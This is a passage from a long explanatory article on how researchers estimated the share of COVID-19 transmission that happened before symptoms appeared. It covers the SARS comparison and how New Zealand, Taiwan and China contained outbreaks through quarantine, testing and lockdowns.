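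Despite all this, they argued that containment "should remain the focus at the moment". Daily cases in China had been falling since mid-February, and they expected the short-term cost of containment to be far lower than the long-term cost of giving it up. They thought other countries could prevent large outbreaks by quickly finding and isolating patients, tracing every contact and quarantining them immediately. Where the virus was already too widespread for that, they recommended social distancing and quarantine of whole communities, which reduce transmission without anyone having to know who is infected.

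This was sound advice, and several places later eliminated local transmission by following much of it. Wilder-Smith and colleagues also accepted that countries might eventually have to settle for slowing the virus, but argued that early efforts would still give hospitals time to prepare. Germany gained time by stopping its first cluster, but new infections kept arriving. In mid-March, about a month after investigators found the last case in that cluster, Bavaria shut down public life.

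## Measuring how much COVID-19 spread before symptoms, 2020 to 2023

Singapore's count of presymptomatic infections, 6.4% of local cases, left out most pairs in which the source and the person they infected kept meeting after the source fell ill. Other researchers included such pairs and used the dates of their symptoms to estimate when the infection happened. Most of these estimates put 40% to 65% of COVID-19 transmission before symptoms. But when researchers deliberately infected volunteers and asked them three times a day how they felt, only 7% of viral emissions came before the first symptom. Both results can be right, because θ depends on who checks for symptoms and which symptoms they count.

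### Working backwards from the dates of symptoms

An infection must have happened one incubation period before the infected person fell ill. Researchers can therefore date it from the serial interval, the time between the two people's first symptoms:

time from the source's first symptoms to the infection = serial interval − incubation period of the infected person

If the result is negative, the source had no symptoms yet.

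Suppose one flatmate falls ill on 10 March and the other on 13 March, and the second can only have caught the virus from the first. The serial interval is three days. If the second flatmate's incubation period was five days, the infection happened on 8 March, two days before the first felt ill. If the incubation period was two days, the infection happened on 11 March, when the first was already ill.

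Researchers don't know the second flatmate's incubation period, so they use the range seen in other patients. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2020) used a distribution with a median of 5.2 days, in which about 93% of people take more than three days to fall ill. If infection was equally likely on any day, there is a 93% chance that the second flatmate, who fell ill three days after the first, was infected before the first had symptoms. For flatmates who fell ill eight days apart, the chance would be about 12%. Averaging these probabilities over many pairs gives an estimate of the presymptomatic share of transmission. This estimate leaves out infections from people who never develop symptoms.

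The average timing of infection differed greatly between COVID-19 and SARS. In *Evidence for transmission of COVID-19 prior to symptom onset*, Tindale, Stockdale and colleagues (2020) found a mean serial interval of 4.2 days and a mean incubation period of 4.9 days in clusters in Singapore, and 4.3 and 7.5 days in clusters in the Chinese city of Tianjin. The average infection therefore happened 0.7 days before the source's first symptoms in Singapore and 3.2 days before them in Tianjin. For SARS, the serial interval of 8.4 days in Singapore and the incubation periods estimated in Hong Kong put the average infection two to four days after the source fell ill.

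### An error in an influential estimate

Xi He, Eric Lau and colleagues published one of the most widely used estimates in *Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* (*Nature Medicine*, 2020). They looked for the curve of infectiousness that, combined with known incubation periods, best reproduced the serial intervals in a set of transmission pairs. They concluded that people become infectious 2.3 days before symptoms start.

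Ashcroft, Huisman and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 infectivity profile correction*, found a mistake in the computer code. When a transmission pair was impossible under the curve being tested, the code ignored the pair instead of rejecting the curve. The search began with a curve on which nobody was infectious earlier than 2.5 days before symptoms, so the code ignored two pairs that were impossible under it.

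Correcting the error hardly changed the presymptomatic share, which went from 45.6% to 43.7%, with a 95% range of 26% to 65%. But it spread those infections over more days, which matters for contact tracing:

| Days traced back from first symptoms | Presymptomatic infections covered, original curve | Corrected curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 98% | 61% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 91% |

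German contact tracers looked for contacts from the two days before a patient's symptoms began. According to the corrected curve, they would have missed 39% of presymptomatic infections, or about 17% of all infections, even if patients remembered every contact. These figures are uncertain because two days could cover from 40% to 83% of presymptomatic infections. Ashcroft and colleagues could find the error only because He and colleagues had published their data and code.

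A high presymptomatic share is also easier to explain if people become infectious earlier. *Interventions targeting nonsymptomatic cases can be important to prevent local outbreaks* (Lovell-Read, Funk and colleagues, 2020) used a model in which people were infectious for an average of two days before symptoms and caused 48.9% of transmission in that time. To reach that share in two days, people had to be 2.78 times as infectious before symptoms as afterwards. With four days, a factor of about 1.4 would be enough.

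Direct comparisons suggest that people are only modestly more or less infectious before symptoms than after. Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues combined four studies and found that contacts of presymptomatic people were as likely to become infected as contacts of people with symptoms. The range was wide, from about a third as likely to 2.7 times as likely.

### Singapore, Tianjin and Hunan

Most outbreak records don't show for certain who infected whom. In *Estimating the generation interval for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, Ganyani, Kremer and colleagues (2020) analysed 54 cases from Singapore and 135 from Tianjin. When a patient had no known source, the researchers treated everyone else in the same cluster as a possible source and repeated the calculation for many combinations of possible sources.

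The main analysis of the Singapore and Tianjin data assumed that an unknown source had fallen ill before the person they infected. But when a disease spreads before symptoms, the person infected can fall ill first if their incubation period is short and the source's is long. Dropping the assumption raised the presymptomatic share from 48% to 66% in Singapore and from 62% to 77% in Tianjin. It also allows implausible links between cases, so neither version is clearly better.

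The largest of these studies, *Transmission heterogeneities, kinetics, and controllability of SARS-CoV-2* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020), used records of 1,178 infected people and 15,648 of their close contacts in Hunan, the province south of Hubei. The researchers reconstructed the chains of infection 100 times, each time choosing sources and infection dates that fitted the records of travel, contacts and symptoms.

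| Data | Presymptomatic share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' pairs, corrected by Ashcroft and colleagues | 44% | 26–65% |
| Ferretti and colleagues' 40 pairs from several countries | 37% | 28–45% |
| Singapore, unknown sources fell ill first (Ganyani and colleagues) | 48% | 32–67% |
| Singapore, without that assumption | 66% | 45–84% |
| Tianjin, unknown sources fell ill first (Ganyani and colleagues) | 62% | 50–76% |
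| Tianjin, without that assumption | 77% | 65–87% |
| Hunan, as observed (Sun and colleagues) | 63% | 60–67% |

The narrow range for Hunan reflects the amount of data and leaves out most of the uncertainty about the method. *Infectivity, susceptibility, and risk factors associated with SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, a separate analysis of the same 1,178 people, estimated a similar share, 59%. But it put peak infectiousness 1.8 days before symptoms, whereas Sun and colleagues put it 0.1 days before.

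Direct counting gave a much lower minimum, as it had in Singapore. Zhang, Muscatello and colleagues (2020, *Role of presymptomatic transmission of COVID-19*) attributed at least 15 of 100 infections in Beijing to people who did not yet have symptoms. The earliest of these infections came from contact five days before the source fell ill.

### Isolation, growth and memory

The Hunan records show how much isolation can raise the measured share of presymptomatic transmission. Patients isolated within two days of their first symptoms had caused 87% of their onward infections before symptoms began, compared with 48% for those isolated after more than six days.

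Sun and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how infectious patients would have remained without isolation. This lowered the presymptomatic share from 63% to 52–53%. At that share and their R0 of 2.19, perfect isolation at first symptoms would leave R at about 1.2. Ganyani and colleagues warned that isolation and quarantine had probably inflated their estimates too, but didn't correct for it.

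A growing epidemic causes a similar distortion. If every infected person infects one other on day three, before symptoms, and another on day eight, after symptoms begin, the true presymptomatic share is one half. But if cases double every five days, twice as many people are on day three of their infection as on day eight, so investigators who study the infections on a particular day will find that two thirds are presymptomatic. In practice the effect is smaller because most infections happen closer to the start of symptoms. Ferretti and colleagues calculated that early growth in China would have raised the measured θ from 0.62 to 0.68.

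Errors in memory and contact tracing can make the estimate of presymptomatic spread too high or too low. Patients who forget a day of mild tiredness give too late a date for their first symptoms, so infections they caused that day look presymptomatic. Studies can also miss presymptomatic spread, because patients may forget people they met before they had reason to pay attention, and tracers who ask about only the last two days won't hear about earlier contacts.

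In Wuhan, 200 of 240 patients with no link to a wet market said they hadn't been near anyone with respiratory symptoms. Ferretti and colleagues accepted that some had probably forgotten or hadn't noticed, especially before people knew about the disease, but doubted that this explained all 200.

### Dividing R0 among four routes

Christophe Fraser, who led the 2004 study, was also the senior member of Ferretti's group. The group used a similar model of infectiousness over time but divided R0 into four parts according to how the infection happened. One part, environmental transmission, is infection through contamination that an ordinary contact interview would not link to any particular person.

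| Route | Infections per case | Share of R0 |
|---|---|---|
| From people who later develop symptoms | 0.9 | 47% |
| From people with symptoms | 0.8 | 38% |
| Through the environment | 0.2 | 10% |
| From people who never develop symptoms | 0.1 | 6% |
| Total | 2.0 | 100% |

θ, defined as the share of transmission other than direct transmission from people with symptoms, was 0.62, with a range of 0.50 to 0.92. Perfect isolation of people with symptoms would therefore leave R at about 1.2. Presymptomatic transmission alone was almost enough to keep the epidemic going.

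This division is less certain than the table suggests. The 10% for environmental transmission was assumed from anecdotal reports that tracers could link most cases to a close contact. The presymptomatic share is also uncertain. If environmental and asymptomatic transmission are excluded, the model attributes 55% of the remaining infections to people who did not yet have symptoms, compared with 37% in the group's own analysis of 40 pairs. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, but if the lower figure were correct and R0 were 2.0, perfect isolation of people with symptoms would bring the reproduction number below 1.

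The small share of transmission attributed to people who never develop symptoms was based on Singapore's experience. By 5 March 2020, investigators there, with help from the police, had linked 75 of 92 local cases to a known patient or place. If many sources had never fallen ill, more cases should have gone unlinked. This is consistent with the reports from Wuhan, where most patients remembered nobody who was ill, because the Singapore investigators made their links afterwards, when sources who had felt well at the time had developed symptoms. Ferretti and colleagues cautioned that Singapore's outbreak was still small and had not involved children.

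They then used the equations from 2004 to calculate how fast contact tracing had to be. They estimated that the average generation time was only five days, so people who caught the virus from a patient would soon be infecting others. They concluded that manual tracing, which could take a week, was too slow and that contacts had to be notified almost instantly, so they proposed a phone app. If the faster growth in western Europe reflected a higher R0, even instant tracing would need almost everyone to use the app and comply with it.

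That conclusion may be too pessimistic because the model left out the benefit of tracing the contacts of contacts, which could reach people before they became infectious. It may also be too optimistic because the 2004 equations overestimate the benefit of tracing when isolation is imperfect, as Fraser's earlier group had found.

### Infections that never cause symptoms

In January 2021, Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms* that 59% of transmission came from people without symptoms. They calculated this widely quoted figure from assumptions based on earlier studies and did not measure it in an outbreak.

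They assumed that half of the people who develop symptoms do so within five days, that infectiousness peaks on day five, and that almost all transmission happens within a ten-day period. They also assumed that 30% of infected people never have symptoms and that these people are 75% as infectious as the rest. The share of transmission from people who never have symptoms is then

0.30 × 0.75 / (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70) = 24%

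In the model's baseline, 59% of transmission came from people without symptoms, including 35% from people who had yet to develop them. Moving the peak of infectiousness one day earlier raised the total to 67%, and moving it one day later lowered it to 51%. Even with a peak two days later and no transmission from people who never have symptoms, the total was above 25%.

Later evidence supports a smaller contribution from infections that never cause symptoms. Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues reviewed 130 studies covering 28,426 infected people. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find that anywhere from 2% to 90% had no symptoms, so they gave no overall average. In the 46 studies that began with contact tracing or an outbreak investigation, an average of 19% had no symptoms, though a similar new study could still find between 2% and 70%.

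In the same review, people who never had symptoms infected their contacts about a third as often as people with symptoms. Using 19% and one third in the formula above, people who never have symptoms account for about 7% of transmission. Ferretti and colleagues had reached nearly the same share, though they assumed that 40% of infected people never have symptoms and that these people are only a tenth as infectious as the rest. In Johansson and colleagues' model, a share of about 7% or 8% lowers θ from 59% to roughly 50%.

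The true contribution could be higher, because infection rates are measured per contact, and someone who feels well may meet more people than someone with a cough, and for longer. Immunity may also change this contribution. In one study in the review, 49% of health workers who caught the virus a second time had no symptoms, compared with about 17% of those infected for the first time.

### Volunteers under daily observation

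All the estimates so far are uncertain because they depend on people noticing they are ill and later remembering when the illness began. In 2021 researchers in London removed much of this uncertainty by infecting volunteers on purpose. *Viral emissions into the air and environment after SARS-CoV-2 human challenge* (Zhou, Singanayagam and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for healthy, unvaccinated adults aged 18 to 30. Each received a small dose of the original virus as nasal drops and stayed alone in a room for at least 14 days. Of the 34 people in the analysis, 18 became infected.

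The researchers swabbed the volunteers' noses and throats every day. They also collected virus from the air about a metre from each person's head, from surfaces and hands, and from a mask each volunteer wore for an hour every morning. The volunteers filled in a symptom diary three times a day. Only 7% of emissions came before the first reported symptom, and only 2% before the first positive lateral flow test, the kind of rapid test people later used at home.

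This is the most direct evidence about when people release the virus, because the researchers knew the exact time of infection and started sampling before anyone felt ill. If the amount of virus people emit is a fair guide to how many others they infect, and everyone isolated perfectly at the first symptom they could detect, a virus with an R0 of 3 would have an R of about 0.2, and COVID-19 would be as easy to contain as SARS.

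Zhou and colleagues concluded more modestly that frequent self-testing and isolation at the first symptoms could reduce transmission. But if only half of people isolated at their first symptom, R would still be about 1.6. Early COVID-19 symptoms are also easily mistaken for a cold, tiredness or hay fever, so people would have to isolate many times for every real infection.

The 7% figure is probably lower than the field estimates mainly because the volunteers noticed symptoms earlier. They knew they had been exposed, had little else to do, and had to record how they felt every few hours. According to Imperial College London's *COVID-19 human challenge study reveals more insights into how virus spreads* (2023), their symptoms began two days after exposure on average, and the amount of infectious virus peaked at about five days. In field studies, people typically report symptoms starting about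 five days after infection. If the volunteers had taken that long to notice symptoms, much of the virus they released on days two to five would have counted as presymptomatic.

The visitor from Shanghai, for example, seemed well to her German colleagues, but a volunteer with her vague symptoms would have recorded them in the diary, and any virus released afterwards would have counted as symptomatic. The estimate of θ for smallpox likewise depends on whether the fever or the later rash counts as the first symptom.

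Behaviour probably explains some of the remaining gap. The volunteers lived alone, so the study measured how much virus they released, not whom they would have infected. People who feel ill often stay at home, which raises the presymptomatic share of infections even if the timing of virus release doesn't change. But this effect would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. If 7% of emissions come before symptoms, people would have to cut their contacts by about 90% as soon as they felt any symptoms to bring the presymptomatic share of infections to 43%.

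Putting the virus directly into the nose may also have made symptoms start earlier than in an ordinary infection. The volunteers were all young and healthy, and older people may notice different symptoms at different times.

To calculate the 7% figure, Zhou and colleagues added up the logarithms of the amounts of viral genetic material instead of the amounts themselves. On that scale, a sample with a million copies counts only twice as much as one with a thousand. The true share of virus released before symptoms could therefore be lower or higher than 7%, depending on when the people who released the most virus did so. Two volunteers released 86% of the airborne virus, mostly over a few days, so 18 people are too few to estimate the share precisely.

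How ill people felt was also a poor guide to how much virus they released. One volunteer without symptoms released large amounts, including live virus in the mask on several days. Isolating people when their symptoms began would have missed this volunteer.

The challenge study gives a plausible lower limit for θ in a population where people monitor themselves constantly and act on even mild symptoms. The field estimates, which are around one half after correcting for isolation, better describe the problem health departments faced in 2020.

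### Viral load in SARS and COVID-19

The timing of viral load makes it unlikely that SARS seemed different only because people noticed its symptoms sooner, even though θ depends so much on who is watching for symptoms. In the SARS patients from Amoy Gardens, viral load peaked on about the tenth day of illness. For COVID-19, Johansson and colleagues cite a review of 17 studies that put peak infectiousness between three days before the first symptoms and about one day after them.

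Even the London volunteers, who noticed their symptoms unusually early, reached their peak only about three days after the first symptom, a week earlier in the illness than SARS patients did. If the SARS patients had kept diaries, some would probably have recorded their first symptoms sooner, which would make the gap wider.

The comparison isn't exact, because the SARS figure is for viral genetic material and the London figure is for infectious virus. The volunteers' results also showed that the amount of virus in the nose doesn't fully determine how much someone releases. But a difference of a week is large compared with the time patients took to reach hospital. On these figures, someone admitted four days after falling ill would arrive about six days before the peak with SARS, and at least a day after it with COVID-19.

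## Containing COVID-19 without waiting for symptoms, and what explains the difference from SARS

So much COVID-19 transmission happened before or soon after symptoms began that isolating sick people was not enough to stop it. New Zealand, Taiwan and mainland China still ended local outbreaks, sometimes for months at a time, by also applying measures to people who felt well.

### New Zealand

New Zealand recorded 1,499 confirmed and probable cases between 26 February and 22 May 2020, according to *Model-free estimation of COVID-19 transmission dynamics from a complete outbreak*. Of these people, 575 had recently been abroad. From 16 March, the government told all arrivals to isolate themselves for 14 days, and on 20 March it closed the border to everyone except citizens and residents. From 10 April, arrivals spent the 14 days in government-run quarantine facilities.

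New Zealand's prime minister announced a national lockdown when the country had 102 cases and no deaths, according to *Non-pharmaceutical strategies win coronavirus disease 2019 battle in New Zealand*. The strictest stage began on 26 March. People had to stay at home, and schools and non-essential businesses closed. From 22 May to 10 August, the country reported no cases except among people in quarantine after arriving from abroad.

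New Zealand eliminated two more outbreaks, in August–September 2020 and February–March 2021 (Vattiato, Lustig and colleagues, 2023, *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework*). On 17 August 2021, health workers found a case of the more contagious Delta variant with no clear link to the border, and the government immediately imposed another national lockdown. Only about 18% of people were fully vaccinated, according to the Ministry of Health.

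This time the lockdown did not eliminate the virus. One expert told The BMJ that new cases fell from about 80 a day to the low tens. But the virus had spread among people whom health workers struggled to reach, and tracing teams and quarantine facilities soon neared their limits. On 4 October the prime minister said that New Zealand would move away from elimination. The outbreak caused about 9,000 cases in four months, mostly in Auckland, while the share of eligible people with two vaccine doses rose to 90%. A new system of restrictions, meant to limit harm, began on 3 December.

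The Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned concluded in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026) that elimination had saved many lives but was no longer feasible once more transmissible variants arrived. RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026) reports that the commission criticised officials for not preparing an alternative earlier in 2021. The commission recommended that governments present any future elimination strategy as temporary from the start.

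### Taiwan

Taiwan began screening passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day the city's officials announced the outbreak. By the end of 2020, it had 799 confirmed cases and seven deaths among nearly 24 million people, according to *Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan* (Tsou, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Taiwan went 253 days without a local infection while schools and restaurants were open.

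Taiwan contained COVID-19 in large part through border quarantine. From 21 March 2020, everyone who entered Taiwan had to quarantine for 14 days. Between then and the end of February 2021, Taiwan confirmed 786 cases. Ng, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Estimated Effectiveness of Case-Based and Population-Based Interventions*, report that 742 of these were imported, and that doctors diagnosed most of the imported cases during or soon after quarantine.

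*Taiwan ended third COVID-19 community outbreak as forecasted* traces the largest outbreak of the containment period to infected airline pilots and an airport hotel that broke quarantine rules by housing quarantined flight crews with local guests. Fewer than 1% of people had been vaccinated when the outbreak began, and the Alpha variant caused 14,311 local infections in 2021. The government tightened restrictions on 15 May, and daily trips in Taipei fell by about half. Local cases returned to zero within 100 days, according to *The emergence and successful elimination of SARS-CoV-2 dominant strains*.

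Taiwan also stopped a small outbreak of Delta that June. Health workers tested more than 14,000 residents of the affected area and had the outbreak under control within ten days. So even a more contagious variant could be contained, at least when responders found it early and in a small town.

Omicron, which was even more contagious than earlier variants, ended containment. Taiwan suppressed a first Omicron outbreak in January and February 2022, but waves of infection spread across the island from April, as *Emergence and Persistent Dominance of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2.3.7 Variant, Taiwan* describes. Policy was also changing, since Omicron caused milder illness and Taiwan was following other countries in lifting restrictions.

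### Mainland China

After the Wuhan lockdown and restrictions on tens of millions of other people brought the first wave down, China tried to end every new outbreak as it appeared. By 31 May 2022 it had ended 101 of them, including some caused by Delta and Omicron, according to *Threshold conditions for curbing COVID-19 with a dynamic zero-case policy*.

Besides locking down cities, authorities tested the population every two to four days, traced the contacts of contacts, and moved infected people and their contacts into central quarantine facilities, as *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China* describes. In March 2022, Shenzhen, a city of more than 18 million, locked down for a week and tested everyone repeatedly that week, according to *Effect of Lockdown and Mass Testing for the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Epidemic*.

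*Response to global public health emergency* compares two cities that faced Omicron. Tianjin adopted city-wide testing and restrictions, while Shanghai took a different approach and had 53 times as many confirmed cases, or about 30 times as many per person. The cities may also have differed in other ways, such as how far the virus had spread before anyone noticed, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much of the gap was due to testing.

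China relaxed its rules on 11 November 2022 and abandoned nearly all of them on 7 December. Omicron had made the policy hard to maintain, and people were protesting against lockdowns that disrupted the economy, food supplies and medical care, according to *Was China's zero-COVID policy the right choice?*. Few people had any immunity from earlier infection, and *January 23* says that up to 90% of the population caught the virus in less than a month. That figure is an estimate, since mass testing had stopped, but the virus certainly spread extremely fast once the measures ended.

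### What isolating the sick cannot do

Border quarantine doesn't require knowing who is infected. A traveller who catches the virus the day before a flight may test negative on arrival, but becomes infectious in a quarantine room. Fourteen days is long enough for most infected people either to fall ill or to stop being infectious.

Limits on contact also reduce transmission from infected people whom testing and contact tracing have not found. If everyone meets half as many people, an infected person who feels well infects about half as many others.

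Ng and colleagues estimated how much each kind of measure contributed in Taiwan, assuming an R0 of 2.5. They estimated that 55% of transmission happened before symptoms. In the table, the first row of measures includes finding and isolating cases, tracing contacts and quarantining them for 14 days, and the second includes masks, hygiene and distancing.

| Measures | R | New cases a day after 60 days, starting from 100 cases |
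|---|---|---|
| Isolation, tracing and quarantine | 1.53 | 37,631 |
| General limits on transmission | 1.30 | 481 |
| Both | 0.85 | 1.7 |

Neither was enough alone, even though the model assumed that health workers found 95% of cases and 90% of contacts. The average patient went into isolation five days after falling ill, and Ng and colleagues found that this delay was the most important influence on R in the first row.

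The estimate for general measures is less direct because it comes from the sizes of Taiwan's clusters, but it can be checked against influenza. The R of influenza in Taiwan fell by 47% in early 2020, close to the estimated 48% fall for COVID-19. Influenza also declines with the season, although it declined earlier that winter than in the previous two.

Once a place has eliminated the virus, it can lift most restrictions at home even if R would be well above one, since there is nobody to start an outbreak. A country that tolerates some infections has to keep R at about one on average. Vattiato and colleagues describe a country that switches between loose measures, with a reproduction number of R1, and strict measures, with a reproduction number of R2. The share of time it must spend under strict measures is

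(R1 − 1 + b/i*) / (R1 − R2)

where i* is the number of new infections it tolerates in a given period and b is the number of infected travellers who enter the community in that period. If R1 is 1.5 and R2 is 0.7, the country spends about 63% of its time under strict measures with no infected arrivals, and 75% if arrivals add a tenth of the tolerated number.

This fits New Zealand's experience. Its lockdowns were severe but mostly short, and the Public Health Communication Centre says its average level of restrictions in 2020–21 was lower than in most countries that tried only to suppress or mitigate the virus. The weakness of elimination is that the virus can start another outbreak if it escapes quarantine even once.

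### Testing as a substitute for symptoms

θ counts transmission from people without symptoms because, in the 2004 rule, symptoms are what prompt isolation. If a positive test prompts it instead, the share of transmission before isolation takes the place of θ in the formula, and regular testing can lower that share without any change in the virus. The effect depends on how often people take tests and how long they wait for results.

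Suppose that infected people are equally infectious for eight days and test positive throughout. They feel well the whole time, but isolate perfectly when they get a positive result. If tests are three days apart, the average person waits a day and a half for the next one after becoming infectious. With an immediate result, about 19% of transmission happens before isolation. With a two-day wait for the result, it is 44%. For an R0 of 2.5, R is then:

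| Time between tests | Immediate result | Result after one day | Result after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 3 days | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.09 |
| 7 days | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.70 |

A fast test can be better than a slower, more accurate one. Testing every three days gives an R of about 0.84 if results are immediate but the test misses 30% of infected people each time, compared with 1.09 if the test is perfect but results take two days. Larremore, Wilder and colleagues (2021) came to the same conclusion in *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening*, using a more realistic model in which viral load rises and falls over the infection.

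These calculations assume that everyone takes part. With immediate results every three days, R rises from 0.47 to 0.88 if one person in five never tests or isolates. Frequent testing is also not enough to contain a much more contagious virus. With the R0 of 6 that Vattiato and colleagues used for Delta, testing every three days with a one-day wait for results leaves R at about 1.9, and daily testing leaves it at 1.1. This helps explain why Chinese cities combined mass testing with lockdowns.

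Lovell-Read and colleagues studied a different use of testing, to stop imported cases from starting an outbreak when resources are limited. They compared putting more effort into finding people with symptoms, people without symptoms, or both. Doing both nearly always reduced the risk most, even though they assumed that people without symptoms were much harder to find. This is partly because they also assumed that extra effort on either group brings diminishing returns, which favours dividing it. That assumption is reasonable, since the first few clinics or testing sites in a city probably find more cases than the last few.

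Phone apps were meant to speed up contact tracing. An app can record a meeting only if both people use it. About 28% of people in England and Wales used the NHS COVID-19 app, so it could record only about 8% of meetings. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, still estimated that it prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 cases in its first three months, depending on the method. But infections kept rising that winter, so the app slowed the epidemic without containing it. New Zealand released its app on 20 May 2020, two days before the country's first wave ended, so the app can't have contributed much.

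### Exchanging the values for SARS and COVID-19

The 2004 isolation formula offers a simple test of whether θ explains the different outcomes. Suppose that SARS has an R0 of 3 and a θ of 0.11, and that COVID-19 has an R0 of 2.5 and a θ of 0.45, which is near the middle of the field estimates. If isolation at first symptoms is 90% effective, R is 0.60 for SARS and 1.26 for COVID-19. Exchanging only θ reverses the outcome:

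| | θ of 0.11 | θ of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| SARS (R0 of 3) | 0.60 | 1.52 |
| COVID-19 (R0 of 2.5) | 0.50 | 1.26 |

Exchanging only R0 changes neither outcome. SARS would still shrink, at 0.50, and COVID-19 would grow slightly faster, at 1.52.

These values are illustrative, and the true ones are uncertain. With an R0 of 2.5, a COVID-19 outbreak would shrink under 90% isolation if θ were below one third. Most field estimates of θ are higher, but some of their ranges extend below one third.

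The result is more sensitive to the effectiveness of isolation. If only half of people with symptoms isolate, R is 1.81 for COVID-19 and 1.67 for SARS, so neither is contained. Many health systems also fell far short of 90% effective isolation. Vattiato and colleagues assumed in their model of Delta that testing would find 45% of people with symptoms, on average four days after they fell ill. In that model, testing, tracing, isolation and quarantine together reduced transmission by only about 8% to 12%.

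The same formula helps explain why containment worked for a while. At an R of 1.26, a country needs to cut contacts by only about another 21% to bring R below one, which people might achieve with masks and fewer large gatherings. Delta's R0 was 6. With θ unchanged, that makes R about 3.0 under 90% isolation, and the country needs to cut contacts by 67%. Vaccination makes up some of the difference, but New Zealand had vaccinated few people when Delta arrived.

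A highly contagious virus can also keep spreading despite isolation even when θ is low. A virus with Delta's R0 and the θ of SARS would have an R of 1.19 under 90% isolation. R0 therefore strongly affected how long countries could contain COVID-19, although it doesn't explain why the original virus escaped containment and SARS did not.

### Other explanations for the difference

The most important of the other explanations is probably that COVID-19 was usually milder than SARS. Mild symptoms raise θ, if θ includes spread between first symptoms and isolation, because people who mistake their symptoms for a cold keep infecting others. They also make isolation less effective, since even people who suspect they have the virus may not stay at home for a slight cough. If SARS had been so mild that only half of patients isolated, it would have escaped containment despite its low θ. Thompson and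 colleagues add that people are more willing to follow public health measures against a disease they fear, such as Ebola.

COVID-19 was also harder to control because its generation time is shorter. A two-day delay in isolation is about a quarter of a generation for SARS but over 40% of one for COVID-19, so the same delay allows more transmission before isolation and raises θ. If isolation is immediate, the shorter generation time doesn't change R. It also gave the virus more generations to grow before each response. Once R is below one, however, a shorter generation time ends the outbreak sooner. An outbreak that takes eleven generations to die out lasts about 13 weeks with SARS's generation time and less than eight with COVID-19's.

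COVID-19 also reached more places before they had introduced control measures. By the end of February 2020, 46 countries outside China had reported cases, whereas SARS caused sustained outbreaks in only about half a dozen places. Far more people were travelling from China than in 2003, which helped COVID-19 spread. Neither the number of places nor the volume of travel acts through θ, although a high θ lets more infected travellers leave undetected.

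More imported cases make an outbreak larger, but they don't turn a shrinking one into a growing one unless they overwhelm hospitals or contact tracers. If isolation holds R at 0.6, each imported case leads to an average of 2.5 cases, including itself, before the chain dies out. Seeding SARS in 46 countries instead of six would have produced many more of these clusters, whereas any one of them could have started an epidemic of COVID-19 at an R of 1.26. Taiwan is also evidence against giving travel too much weight, because it had one of the lowest infection rates in the world even though experts considered it at high risk due to its close links with China.

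Hospitals played a larger part in spreading SARS than in spreading COVID-19. This made isolation more effective against SARS, because hospitals can separate patients, give staff protective equipment and record visitors. This difference affected containment separately from θ, but the two share a cause. SARS spread in hospitals because patients were most infectious when they were ill enough to be there.

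The speed of the response cannot explain the overall difference between SARS and COVID-19, since China raised the alarm and developed tests much sooner for COVID-19. It may explain some of the differences between countries in 2020. Tsou and colleagues calculated that Taiwan introduced its first border measure 21 days before its first case, while 49 other countries introduced theirs an average of six days after their first cases. They counted any control on international travel, including screening, although they call this the time to border closure. A fast response acts through θ only when it shortens the time between infection and isolation. Otherwise it helps by keeping cases few enough for tracers and laboratories to handle.

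Political will affected how strictly and how long governments applied measures. Thompson and colleagues write that people in South Korea accepted mass testing and contact tracing, which reduced transmission early in the pandemic, while Italy and Britain needed stricter measures. If Western governments had acted as New Zealand did, more of them might have eliminated the virus for a time, though countries with long land borders would have found it harder to quarantine every arrival.

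But containing COVID-19 required more political will than containing SARS. Most of the burden of controlling SARS fell on patients, their contacts and hospital staff, and it lasted a few months. Containing COVID-19 meant restricting people who were almost certainly not infected, with no obvious end until vaccines arrived. China did this for nearly three years, then gave it up. Political will is a separate factor from θ, but a government needs more of it when θ is high.

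Taiwan faced both diseases. Its government had learned from its mistakes in 2003 and was better prepared in 2020. Even so, isolation, tracing and quarantine alone would have left the R of COVID-19 at about 1.5, according to Ng and colleagues' model. The comparison with SARS isn't exact, because Taiwan reduced contact between people then too, but it is hard to attribute an R of 1.5 to a slow or unwilling government.

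Thompson and colleagues reach a similar judgement in their 2026 review, calling the large share of transmission from people without symptoms a key reason why COVID-19 still circulates and SARS does not. They describe R0 and θ together as "a useful rule of thumb", but list many influences that the two numbers don't include, such as people's ability to afford quarantine, coordination between governments, and the place and season in which an outbreak begins. Some of these, such as place and season, can't explain the difference between SARS and COVID-19, because both seem to have started in Chinese cities in November or December, when many people have coughs and fevers from other causes.

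### How much delay control can tolerate

An R below one shows that an outbreak is shrinking, but not how easily it could start growing again. Parag's *How to measure the controllability of an infectious disease?* proposes two measures of this safety margin, borrowed from control engineering.

The gain margin is the factor by which infections could increase before control fails. If it is 2, an outbreak stays under control unless a new variant or looser rules double transmission. The delay margin is how much later measures could take effect before control fails. If it is seven days, authorities will lose control if tracing and isolating people takes over a week longer than it does now.

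In the simplest case the gain margin is 1/R and the delay margin adds nothing. But isolation also prevents later infections, so those that remain follow each other more quickly. Parag gives an example with an R0 of 4 and two sets of measures that both reduce R to 0.5. Under one set, delay alone could not make the outbreak grow again. The other shortened the generation time to about two days, and the delay margin for one simulated epidemic was only about 4.2 days. A delay of 3.5 days brought that epidemic close to growing out of control, with infections rising and falling in large waves.

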